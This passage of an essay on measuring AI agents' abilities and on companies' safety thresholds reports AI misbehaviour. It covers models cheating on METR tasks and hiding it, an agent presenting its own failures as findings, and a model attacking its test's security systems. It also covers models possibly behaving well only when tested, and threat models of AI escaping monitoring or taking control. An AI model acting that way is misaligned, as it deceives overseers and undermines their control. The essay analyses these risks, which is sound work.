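| As success | Over 270 hours | |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work, which shows how little data was left after METR discarded the cheating attempts. Marking cheating as failure underrates a model that could have solved the task honestly but found a quicker way, while marking it as success credits the model with software it never wrote. METR does not consider any of the three figures reliable. The lowest is the most useful because it counts only work that METR accepted as honest, and so gives a rough minimum. METR concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term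 trend that Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models.

How often a model cheats depends partly on the test. METR thinks a task's wording and the prompts in the harness can change the rate.

METR found the visible misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because if OpenAI can catch a model cheating and concealing it, it can probably catch more dangerous tendencies too. METR gives some of the credit to OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's written reasoning, since a model punished for what it writes there may learn to hide its intentions. METR would worry more about a future model that appeared to cheat much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. The worry is reasonable, but it means that outside testers can't learn much from a falling rate of cheating. METR says that telling honesty from concealment requires deep access to a company's internal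 systems, which a test before release does not provide.

### Tasks without an answer key

All the tasks behind the original chart could be checked automatically, and *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) pointed out that reinforcement learning works best on such tasks. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, each attempt is scored, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

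Suppose a model fixes a software bug in 5 attempts out of 100. A program can test all 100 within minutes and pick out the five that worked. Training then makes the model more likely to do whatever those five had in common. Repeating this over many bugs can turn an occasional success into a dependable skill. The same method works in mathematics when the answer is known or a computer can check the proof.

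Choosing a research direction does not fit this method. Nobody can tell whether the choice was good until months later, and even then the result may depend more on luck or execution than on the choice itself. A company could pay experts to rate the model's proposals instead, but experts are slow and expensive, and they disagree. The model might also learn to write proposals that impress the experts without being good.

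Epoch AI's findings fit this explanation. Progress had sped up on three of the measures it examined, and these three were concentrated in programming and mathematics. It cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks with less obvious answers.

Companies could also train on any task that METR can grade automatically, so a chart built from such tasks will tend to show AI at its best. Tasks that only people can grade avoid this problem, but METR can run far fewer of them.

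The November update includes some of these anyway. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two. In the first, models had to design a new evaluation of AI. No program can check whether an evaluation measures something that matters and is hard to cheat on, so METR's researchers scored the designs themselves. They considered none of them useful.

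In the second task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR (2026) had already tried this kind of task in September, testing Claude Opus 5.5 on a set of arguments with human ratings. The task is relevant to AI research because researchers often have to choose between plausible arguments before anyone can run an experiment. However, it only partly avoids the training problem. Once people have rated the arguments, a program can compare a model's scores with theirs, and a company could train on the difference.

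Mythos 5 had shown a similar weakness in June. It solved some software tasks that every public model METR had tested before had failed, but on an open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success and which information to prioritise.

Judgement seems to be improving. METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for the models of a year before. Nobody found the newer models' work useful, so the bar was presumably lower than anything METR would want to adopt. Still, the improvement weakens the idea that training on checkable tasks improves nothing else. There is no doubling time for judgement, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticised AI benchmarks, welcomed the more creative tests and was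 not surprised by the results.

OpenAI reported the same week that its models do worse on the tasks its own employees give them than on METR's original tasks. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the difference is large enough to discredit forecasts based on the chart.

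## From test tasks to whole jobs

OpenAI's researchers now hand agents a large share of their daily work, and nobody designed that work to be easy to score. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which came out on November 18, measures how often the agents finish it without anyone stepping in. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the results:

| Time a person would need | Unaided success, March 2026 | Unaided success, October 2026 |
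|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

AI agents' success varies greatly between kinds of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model).

According to OpenAI's September report of the same name, an AI classifier at that time judged whether the agent had succeeded, and OpenAI left out sessions with an uncertain outcome. The human times were estimates, since nobody had timed a person on these tasks. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

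*Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026) reports that about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a human to steer or contribute, although AI wrote most of the production code. This figure looks worse than OpenAI's, but the two are hard to compare because a change that needed one brief correction presumably counts the same as one that an engineer mostly directed.

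An agent that fails half the time can still be very useful if its failures are easy to spot. The Rundown AI describes an OpenAI survey of 101 people in which the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. OpenAI's researchers also complained about the agents' poor research judgement and "AI slop".

### Naam's case against the charts

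Naam compares these in-house results with what benchmarks would predict. He uses estimates that convert a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, into a METR time horizon. He also estimates the length of task that agents finish 80% of the time inside each company. For the same models, the benchmark horizon is 33 times as long as the one inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. The ratios are 111 and 114 for the original AI 2027 scenario, a 2025 forecast in which AI soon automates its own development.

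The benchmark estimate of the horizon for the best models available on September 1 is 26.7 hours. Naam puts this at 133 times OpenAI's in-house horizon and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply in-house horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

Twelve minutes sounds absurd for agents that finish nearly half of the two-to-four-hour tasks. But OpenAI's success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, so it also rises slowly as they get shorter. A rough check is to run METR's curve through OpenAI's two figures for each month, treating the tasks in each band as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long:

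| Required success rate | Implied horizon, March | Implied horizon, October |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

A curve through two points is crude, and the 80% figures lie far outside the range of the data. Still, 16 minutes is close to Naam's estimate. The table also suggests that his claim of a widening gap depends on the reliability required. The 80% horizon barely changed in seven months, while the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's trend.

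Naam responds to three objections, one of which is that the Epoch index may be the wrong measure. A large gap remains even without the index. METR's own result for GPT-6 Astra is a 50% horizon of about a working week, or 40 hours, which is about 18 times the 2.2 hours in the table.

A second objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies whose data he uses. That could affect the ratios of 133 and 177, which involve the best models from any company, but it cannot explain the ratio of 33, which compares OpenAI's models with benchmark estimates for those same models. The closest figure Anthropic has published is that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August. Humans supervised that work, so the figure does not give a comparable horizon.

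The third objection is that some tasks may be impossible. A researcher might ask an agent to fix a problem that has no fix, or forget to give it a file it needs. If 15% of tasks were like this, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the possible ones to reach 80% overall. Correcting the October figures for this would raise the 80% horizon from 16 minutes to about half an hour, which is a big change but far less than 33-fold.

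Differences in the human timings could explain more of the gap. METR times people who are new to the project, and its original study found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's regular maintainers to fix the same problems. If OpenAI estimated how long its own experienced staff would take, a two-hour task at OpenAI might take METR's testers more than a day. That could account for most of the gap at 50%, though OpenAI did not specify in its September report whose time it was estimating.

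Researchers' choices about what to delegate also affect the results. The Rundown AI points out that OpenAI's mix of tasks changed between March and October. If researchers learned which jobs suit an agent, the success rate would rise even with the same model. If they instead handed over harder jobs of the same length, the figures would understate the improvement.

Naam is right that an employer cannot treat METR's hours as hours of an employee's work. But he goes too far in concluding that the charts are wrong. Much of the gap may come from using two different measures, and a constant difference between them would not affect the growth rate. His best evidence is the slow growth at 80% reliability, since a company that wants to stop supervising its agents needs them to be at least that reliable.

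### Epoch tries to automate itself

Epoch AI avoided the problem of human timings by judging AI's work as it would judge an employee's. It began in February 2026, when its researcher Anson Ho tried to automate three of his own tasks; *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes the failures. Claude Code built a working website for an economic model, but many of the site's predictions were very different from the original's. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article that, even after about forty comments, had so many small errors that Ho would rather have started again. ChatGPT's browser agent copied an article into a newsletter and made up the footnotes.

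In October, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its regular work. The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background as a new employee would get, and one attempt per task with no human help. Staff scored the work against the requirements they would use for a colleague. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely leave the task to AI.

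The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that this is still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of that work if a person had submitted it. The models may also have met the easier requirements first, so 65% doesn't mean that AI is two thirds of the way to automation.

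The models did best at coding and data analysis, and worst at tasks that required judgement. In a pilot experiment, Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22% of its runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's graphics to imitate, but it drew a cluttered chart, while a human designer drew a simple one.

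Hong reports that when Epoch repeated the trial in November, even the models with the highest scores on its capabilities index, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, fell short.

The average score could understate progress, because Epoch removes tasks that AI has mastered. It dropped a basic chart-making task after Fable 5.1 started producing acceptable charts on most first attempts, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If this continues, the average could stay near 65% while AI takes over more of the office's work.

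Ho expects something similar in his own job. In February, he gave AI a 10% chance of building the website by the end of 2026, 5% for the article and 10% for publishing one, with even odds on all three by early 2029. But he does not expect to lose his job then. If AI writes better podcast questions than the staff, for example, the hard part of the job will be asking good follow-up questions during the recording.

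Even short tasks can be hard to automate if the AI lacks information that the worker has. Epoch AI went through emails that one of its staff had received and asked why AI had not answered them. A reply might take him only five minutes, but it would rely on months of background. To answer an email about a possible job, the AI would need to know whether he was interested and when he was free. To answer a follow-up on a project, it would need to know what he and the sender had said in conversation.

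### Scoring paid work

Epoch's trial covers one small office. Broader tests of paid work differ mainly in what counts as success, and this greatly affects the scores.

In OpenAI's GDPval, experts in an occupation compare work by an AI with work by a professional, without knowing which is which. The score is the share of comparisons that the AI wins or ties. According to Epoch AI's February article, GPT-5.2 had already reached parity with the professionals, while the economic effects of AI remained muted. Both can be true because a GDPval task comes with a clear brief and the files it requires, and a model can win most of its comparisons even if its occasional failures would lose an employer a client.

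The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on 240 freelance projects. People judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work in place of the original freelancer's, so an almost finished project gets no credit. According to a reader's comment on Hong and colleagues' article, the best agent in the early results completed 2.5% of the projects and GPT-5 completed 1.7%. Nearly half of the failures were below a professional standard, and more than a third involved incomplete or malformed files. These models are now more than a year old, so the percentages don't show what current models can do, but they illustrate how severe all-or-nothing scoring is.

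The same rule makes Epoch's results easier to understand. If a task has ten independent requirements and a model meets each one 65% of the time, it will meet all ten in only $0.65^{10}\approx 1.3\%$ of attempts.

AutomationBench uses a program instead of human judges. An agent carries out a business process across several applications, and the program checks whether the right data ended up in the right places. This makes grading objective and cheap, but it limits the test to work with a definite correct result. Even on this work, Astra scored only 41.4%.

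Speed also matters to an employer. On OSWorld 2.0, the test of operating a computer, OpenAI estimated that Astra needed about 40 minutes per task to score 72.6%. GPT-5.6 Sol needed about 75 minutes to score 65.7%.

Researchers also disagree about which occupations to test. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticise GDPval for choosing fields by their share of the economy. They argue that many tasks cannot justify the price of a model like Fable 5.2. Their own benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks in 11 fields where they expect the best AI to be most valuable, such as chip design, law and biology, and leaves out government and property. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first in November, although it did badly at software engineering. This selection of fields makes GDPx a sensible guide for investors but a poor measure of generality, since a general worker should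 also be able to do jobs where AI is less valuable.

### An AI in charge of a shop

Running a business combines many small jobs, and their effects build up over months. In 2025, Anthropic let Claude run a small shop in its office. Claude found suppliers and answered customers, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and told people to send payments to an account it had made up.

More was at stake in the AI-run shop in San Francisco that fell behind on its rent, partly because it employed people. Huxiu blames poor judgement, since the AI also approved requests for leave without considering the consequences. The shop's losses alone prove little, because many new shops lose money in their first months. The late rent and the approved leave are better evidence, because handling rent and leave doesn't take exceptional business skill. An ordinary manager would know that a shop needs someone there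 to serve customers.

### Small errors over many steps

Long jobs give a worker many chances to go wrong. If each step succeeds with probability $p$ and the steps are independent, the chance of completing $n$ steps without an error is $p^n$. A worker who gets each step right 95% of the time finishes 20 steps without an error $0.95^{20}\approx 36\%$ of the time. To finish all 20 without an error 80% of the time, the worker would need to get each step right 98.9% of the time.

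This calculation is too pessimistic for anyone who checks their work. Suppose the worker notices a fraction $c$ of errors and tries each of those steps once more, with the same chance of success. The probability of getting a step right becomes

$$q=p+(1-p)\,c\,p$$

With $p=0.95$, checking makes a large difference:

| Share of errors noticed | Success per step | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
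| None | 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
| Half | 97.4% | 59% | 7% |
| Nine in ten | 99.3% | 86% | 48% |

A worker who notices most mistakes can therefore manage much longer jobs without getting better at the individual steps. Programmers have tests and mathematicians have proof checkers to catch mistakes, which is probably one reason AI can work for so long in those fields.

Some jobs can also be done well despite errors. *Slay the Spire* is a strategy video game in which a single run involves a long series of decisions. Epoch AI found that Astra won 98% of runs at the basic difficulty, where a player can recover from many poor moves. At the hardest difficulty, where recovering is much harder, it won 17%, while top human players win an estimated 85%. The model's skill was the same in both cases, so its success over a long task depended heavily on how much damage each mistake did.

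Checking fails when the worker does not recognise the mistake. In Epoch's pilot experiment, Astra saw that 22% of its runs had returned nothing, but gave the wrong explanation for the failures. If the same model checked again, it might well give the same explanation. The formula assumes that every error is equally likely to be noticed, but a misunderstanding at the start can go unnoticed in every later check.

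Other mistakes can't be undone. While ChatGPT's agent was copying Ho's article, its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the garbled footnotes to more than ten thousand subscribers. Ho was watching and could intervene. A company can reduce this risk by requiring a person's approval before an agent publishes or deletes anything or makes a payment, but then the job still needs a person.

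### Physical work

Most jobs also include work away from a computer. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, defines AGI as AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, and judges that Fable 5.2 is "almost" there. He acknowledges that this definition leaves out the physical world, dealing with other people, and most actual jobs, where using a computer is only one of many tasks. An AI that kept perfect patient records, for example, could not do the rest of a nurse's work.

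Robots have made progress on physical work. In 2025, Physical Intelligence showed robots tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in their training data. The same year, the robot maker Figure reported that its humanoids had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW factory in South Carolina. The factory robots were more reliable, but their job was much narrower because the parts and movements were nearly the same each time. An unfamiliar home has different cupboards, fragile objects and sometimes pets, and a robot that drops a glass cannot retry that step.

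Whether AGI must be able to do physical work depends on what the term is for. An economic definition that covers all jobs has to include physical work, because otherwise "most economically valuable work" would leave out builders, cooks and carers. A definition based on mental ability can reasonably leave out strength and dexterity, as people do when they judge a person's intelligence.

But a robot can fail because of the AI controlling it rather than its body. In 2024, researchers at Stanford steered a two-armed robot called Mobile ALOHA through cooking a three-course meal, so the hardware was good enough when a person supplied the perception and planning. If an AI cannot do the same with the same robot, at least part of what it lacks is mental, and a definition that excludes all physical work would hide that weakness.

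## Where a mild threat begins

Weak memory, poor judgement and clumsy robots limit how many jobs AI can take over, but none of them rules out serious harm. For example, breaking into a hospital's computers doesn't require the ability to cook, tell jokes or remember last month's meetings.

Kaj Sotala, a researcher who has written about catastrophic risks from AI, asks how good an AI would have to be at one "crucial capability", such as hacking or biological warfare, to be dangerous. The answer depends on how much harm one has in mind and what defences the AI faces. For example, an AI would need more skill at biological warfare to pose a major risk if the world were better at detecting and treating disease. Great damage does not always require great intelligence, since a person of ordinary intelligence with authority over a nuclear arsenal could start a world war.

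For the same reason, human-level ability is a poor threshold for danger. AI abilities improve at different rates, so a system that has just become good enough at every part of a dangerous task will probably be far better than people at some parts of it. It may still be hopeless at things the task doesn't require, so a list of things AI can't do is reassuring only if the harm depends on them. Great strength in one skill can also make up for weakness in another. In 2023 an amateur beat a leading Go program by slowly surrounding its stones, which a decent human player would have noticed, yet the program could still beat professionals in ordinary games.

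Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?* tests this idea by leaving out the more exotic parts of AI risk, such as advanced nanotechnology and superhuman persuasion. It finds that speed, memory and better planning are enough for plausible disasters, even if the system can't write poetry or fold clothes. The imagined AI thinks 100 times as fast as a person, so the essay is weak evidence about milder systems. But its point that the danger depends on an AI's surroundings applies to any system. The same AI would be harmless in the Amazon jungle but dangerous in a society where strangers can rent computers and people deal with each other through screens.

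### Ability, propensity, access and defences

In May 2017 a self-spreading program called WannaCry locked computers around the world for ransom. It disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, and computers that had it were safe from WannaCry.

Weak defences are one of four conditions for harm. The others are ability (what a system can do), propensity (what it tends to do, including what it agrees to do for others) and access to the tools and targets it would need. If any one of the four is missing, little harm follows:

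| Missing condition | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Someone asks a 1960s chatbot to rob a bank's computers | It can only rephrase the request |
| Propensity | A skilled model refuses the same request | The would-be thief gets no help |
| Access | A willing model runs on a computer with no network connection | It cannot reach the bank |
| Weak defences | The bank has fixed every flaw the model can find | The attack fails |

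OpenAI relied on these distinctions when it released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to meet its "Critical" threshold for hacking. *Path to Astra* (2026) distinguishes misuse by malicious users from unauthorised actions by the model itself. To limit misuse, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more harmful requests and initially limited its advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to get round its restrictions, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

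OpenAI tested both models for unauthorised actions by giving them very hard hacking tasks and a tempting way to cheat, which was to attack the surrounding security systems. Sol tried this in 56% of the tests, while Astra, the more able model, never did. However, OpenAI ran this test itself, and a model might also have avoided cheating because it recognised that it was being tested.

The four conditions can affect one another. A model that is good enough at hacking could break out of an isolated computer and give itself access. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) warns that a model able to get past isolation and monitoring could undermine the company's control of every other risk. Some conditions can also change much faster than others. A thief who copied a model's weights would gain unrestricted access at once and could then train away its refusals, while a hospital might take months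 to install a security fix. Companies therefore have good reason to base their thresholds mainly on ability, which remains when protections fail.

### How to set a threshold

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares policies from twelve AI developers. A capability threshold in such a policy is a level of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk and need new protections.

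To set a capability threshold, a company starts with a path to harm. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes identifying the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, then finding the smallest set of abilities that would be enough to cause that harm. For example, a gang that wants to hold a hospital's computers to ransom has to get into the network, spread to the important machines, make the backups useless and collect the money without getting caught.

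The company then looks for the step that now stops people. If many gangs can do everything except get into the network, an AI that finds a way in could make all of them dangerous, while one that writes better ransom notes would hardly matter.

We then need a test for that step. For biological weapons, OpenAI divides the path from first idea to release into five stages and asks, for example, whether a model can solve problems in laboratory work. It runs automated tests on every major model and adds slower studies, such as laboratory trials, when it needs more evidence. To measure what the model can do rather than what it tends to do, OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses, with the best harness available. It treats even this result as a minimum, since users may later find ways to get more out of the model.

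Finally, the company sets an alarm below the danger point. DeepMind's "alert thresholds" should go off if a model might reach the dangerous level before the next full assessment. Suppose that a score of 60% on a test marks real danger, that scores rise by 5 points a month, that the company tests every four months, and that a result could be 5 points too low. The alarm should then be at

$$60-(4\times 5)-5=35\%$$

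If progress doubled to 10 points a month, the company would have to lower the alarm to 15% or test every two months.

In practice, nobody knows the danger point or the rate of progress this precisely. Anthropic once used a sixfold safety margin but dropped it in 2024, saying that the science of testing was too immature to support an exact figure. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not "rule out" the Critical level for Astra, and it paused work on the model that did not meet stricter security rules. It reached a firm conclusion 25 days later, so waiting for certainty would have delayed the pause by that long.

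### Small changes in the odds

Uplift is how much an AI raises a person's chance of success at a task, compared with the tools they already have. A small uplift can matter a great deal if many people are trying. Suppose 1,000 people a year attempt some serious crime, and AI raises each one's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.3%:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 1,000 | 1,000 |
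| Chance that each succeeds | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Expected incidents a year | 1 | 3 |
| Chance of at least one incident | 63% | 95% |

Even with AI, 997 of the 1,000 attempts fail on average, so someone who watched a few might conclude that the AI was useless. An experiment would need about 8,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference AI makes. Companies therefore have good reason to test a single difficult step, where success is common enough to measure, but they then have to guess how much that step affects the whole crime.

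AI could also change the number of attempts. If it encouraged 2,000 people to try instead of 1,000, the expected number of incidents would rise to six. Better defences would reduce the number of incidents. With the original 1,000 attempts, stopping two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise succeed would bring the expected number back to one.

The result also depends on what counts as the tools people already have. If each of five new models raised the chance of success by 25% over the one before, no single release would look alarming, but together they would roughly triple that chance ($1.25^5\approx 3.05$). Comparing every model with the same fixed baseline avoids this problem. OpenAI compares help for novice weapon-makers with the tools available in 2021, and DeepMind compares misuse with a world without generative AI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a world with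 only the best models of 2023 as an example of a baseline for its threshold on new weapons.

OpenAI and DeepMind can consider what other developers have already released when they decide how strong their safeguards must be. This is reasonable for one company, since a safeguard achieves less if a rival offers the same help without one. But if every company reasons this way, the least careful one can lower the standard for all. OpenAI tries to limit this effect by promising to stay more protective than the rival and to say publicly when it relaxes a safeguard.

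### What the companies' thresholds cover

The three companies' thresholds cover different dangers:

| Danger | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | **High:** gives novices meaningful help to create known threats. **Critical:** lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without people | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use potentially catastrophic weapons. A separate threshold covers replacing the rare specialists needed for new ones | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. A lower level covers "significant but not severe" harm |
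| Hacking | **High:** automates attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws. **Critical:** finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or invents and carries out new attacks given only a goal | No separate threshold | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Manipulation | No threshold | No threshold | Changes beliefs and behaviour substantially in high-stakes situations (exploratory) |
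| Acting against its developers | Under study | Could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely | Could get round basic oversight and significantly undermine human control (a lower level) |

All three also have thresholds for automating AI research.

OpenAI rates a model High if it makes a known kind of attack much easier, and Critical if it makes a new kind possible. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, while a Critical model needs them during development too. High is the better sign of a mild threat, since a model at that level would let many more people do what criminals already do.

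The gaps in the table reflect choices about what to track, not an absence of danger. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025. OpenAI said persuasion did not fit its criteria for severe harm and needed society-wide solutions. To qualify, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, and new compared with what people could do before. Its harm must also be either immediate or impossible to repair. A slow loss of trust in the news could do great damage and still fail that last requirement.

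### From nuisance to severe harm

OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, sets a much lower bar. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage.

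SB 53 is narrower than these numbers make it look, because the harm must come from a single incident. If criminals used AI in 2,000 separate attacks that each cost $1 million, the damage would total $2 billion, but no single attack would come close to the threshold. The law also covers only certain kinds of conduct: expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes and cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and escape from human control. It would normally not cover a cyberattack that a person directs step by step with an AI's help.

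The definition of "systemic risk" in the European Union's AI Act covers large effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole that could spread widely, and it sets no casualty figure. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI applies this definition to four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The code's bar for reporting is much lower, since a developer that signs it must report a serious incident involving even one death. OpenAI (2026) has published a separate framework explaining how its practices fit both the code and SB 53.

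These definitions can form a rough scale. No company or government uses the scale below, and its boundaries are an interpretation based on whether existing institutions could cope:

| Level | What it means | Example | Nearest definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuisance | People and firms can put it right themselves | Spam, or a vandalised website | None |
| Mild | Serious harm that emergency services, courts and insurers can still contain and repair | A week without computers at several hospitals | A serious incident under the EU code; DeepMind's "significant but not severe" harm; much of what SB 53 calls catastrophic |
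| Severe | Thousands of deaths, or damage that overwhelms the institutions meant to repair it | Long power cuts across a continent, or a new pandemic | OpenAI's severe harm; Anthropic's catastrophic risk |

Much of what SB 53 calls catastrophic counts as "mild" because societies regularly recover from disasters of that size. An airliner crash can kill more than 50 people, and many storms cause over $1 billion in damage. WannaCry cost as much as $4 billion worldwide by some estimates, yet most of the affected hospitals were working normally within about a week. "Mild" here means only that the rest of society keeps functioning, though it is a harsh word for events like these.

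The number of victims is not always the best guide to how severe a threat is. A new disease that has killed ten people could be a more severe threat than an explosion that has killed 1,000. The explosion is over when the rescue begins, but the disease may still be spreading, and nobody yet knows whether doctors can contain it.

### AI that no longer needs people

The milestone at the far end of the scale is a "self-sufficient AI population", which Ajeya Cotra proposed in early 2026 in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence. It is a group of AI systems, together with their machines and power supplies, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

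A self-sufficient AI population would need a large physical industry as well as intelligence. At first, the AIs could save space by making their own software more efficient. To keep growing, they would have to run robots that repair power stations, mine very pure quartz, make it into chips and build new data centres. They would also need to replace materials that ran out and prepare for dangers such as solar storms. Cotra wrote that AI clearly lacked the necessary abilities, but she thought such a population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten.

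Cotra prefers this milestone to AGI because people interpret phrases such as "virtually all cognitive tasks" very differently. It also bears directly on human extinction, since AIs that killed everyone before they could maintain their own power supply would soon shut down. But AIs could take control earlier by persuading or forcing people to do the physical work, so Cotra warns against waiting for self-sufficiency before taking precautions.

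The most doubtful part of Cotra's forecast is its speed. She expects the AI industry to automate itself within about two years of having the necessary technology, because its companies are competitive and like new tools. That seems plausible for software and chip design, but mines, power stations and chip factories take years to build, and robots still struggle in unfamiliar kitchens. Cotra acknowledges that the milestone may also be hard to recognise, because a few people could still be working in a mostly automated industry without anyone knowing whether they were needed.

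### Companies as their own judges

A more immediate problem with the thresholds for less extreme dangers is that the companies write them, test their own models against them and decide what to do about the results. Critics find much of the wording vague, including "meaningful" help and "material" risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique published on LessWrong, concludes that the rewritten framework "isn't much of a commitment". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that it covers only specific, measurable harms that someone has already thought of. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes DeepMind's new lower tier but criticises the company for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

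Anthropic accepts part of this criticism. It says it cannot yet specify which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and that tests fixed in advance may miss new dangers or raise false alarms. This is a fair reason to keep the tests flexible, but it is weaker as a defence of flexible promises, because a company could always interpret an unclear threshold in its own favour.

Critics also worry that companies change their rules as their models approach the thresholds. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original policy promised to pause if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy catastrophically dangerous models without such safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this commitment with plans for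 itself and separate recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. It revised its threshold for automated research in April and July, and its threshold for new weapons in May.

Anthropic replies that a careful company can make the world less safe by pausing, because developers with weaker protections would then set the pace of development. It still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead, or if all its competitors have strong safeguards and its own are worse. The argument about competitors is sensible, but Anthropic also had competitors when it made the original promise. Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a response to more than two years of experience with the policy's benefits and shortcomings.

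OpenAI faced a similar test with Astra. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI had to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, announced that an update was coming. Two weeks later, OpenAI declared Astra Critical under the existing wording and judged, by the standard it had set itself, that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release.

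Because of the threshold, OpenAI paused some work on Astra, delayed parts of the release and began monitoring all use of the model with tools. It estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered, a figure that Constantin (2026) also reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI would have had little reason to accept the delays and expense if it treated its thresholds as mere publicity. But outsiders cannot easily tell how well the process works. In *OpenAI preparedness team*, Constantin (2026) described a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for these assessments in July, which OpenAI denied.

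Outside review could help, but Anthropic's policy does not require it for every risk report. The policy requires a review when a model crosses the automated-research threshold and the company has removed important information from the public report. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, can also request one, though that review may stay private. SB 53 adds some legal pressure by requiring large developers to publish their frameworks, follow them, and explain any major change within 30 days. The law lets developers choose their own thresholds, so they can still weaken them, but they must do so publicly.

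## Finding and exploiting security flaws

Hacking is the easiest to test of the dangers that AI companies' thresholds cover. A program can check whether an attack worked, and testers can attack copies of real software without hurting anyone. Companies can use the same checks to train their models, so it isn't surprising that AI has become very good at hacking.

### Three stages of an attack

An attacker first needs a flaw, a mistake that lets someone make a program do something its makers never intended. The attacker then has to turn the flaw into an exploit, a working way to take advantage of it. Many flaws only crash a program, and it can take great skill to get from a crash to control of the machine. That machine is rarely the one the attacker wants, so the last step is to move through the network, for example from a hospital receptionist's computer to the server that holds the hospital's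 records.

Testers measure these stages separately because one weak stage can make most attacks fail, even if the AI is good at the others. Suppose an AI finds a flaw in 90% of its targets, builds an exploit for 10% of those flaws, and reaches its goal with half of those exploits. It succeeds against $0.9\times 0.1\times 0.5=4.5\%$ of targets. Finding a flaw in every target would raise that only to 5%, but building exploits for 90% of the flaws it already finds would raise it to about 40%.

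Defenders often need only the first stage, finding flaws, because they can fix a flaw in their own software without attacking anything. An AI that improves only at finding flaws is therefore less worrying than one that improves at the other two stages.

### From puzzles to whole networks

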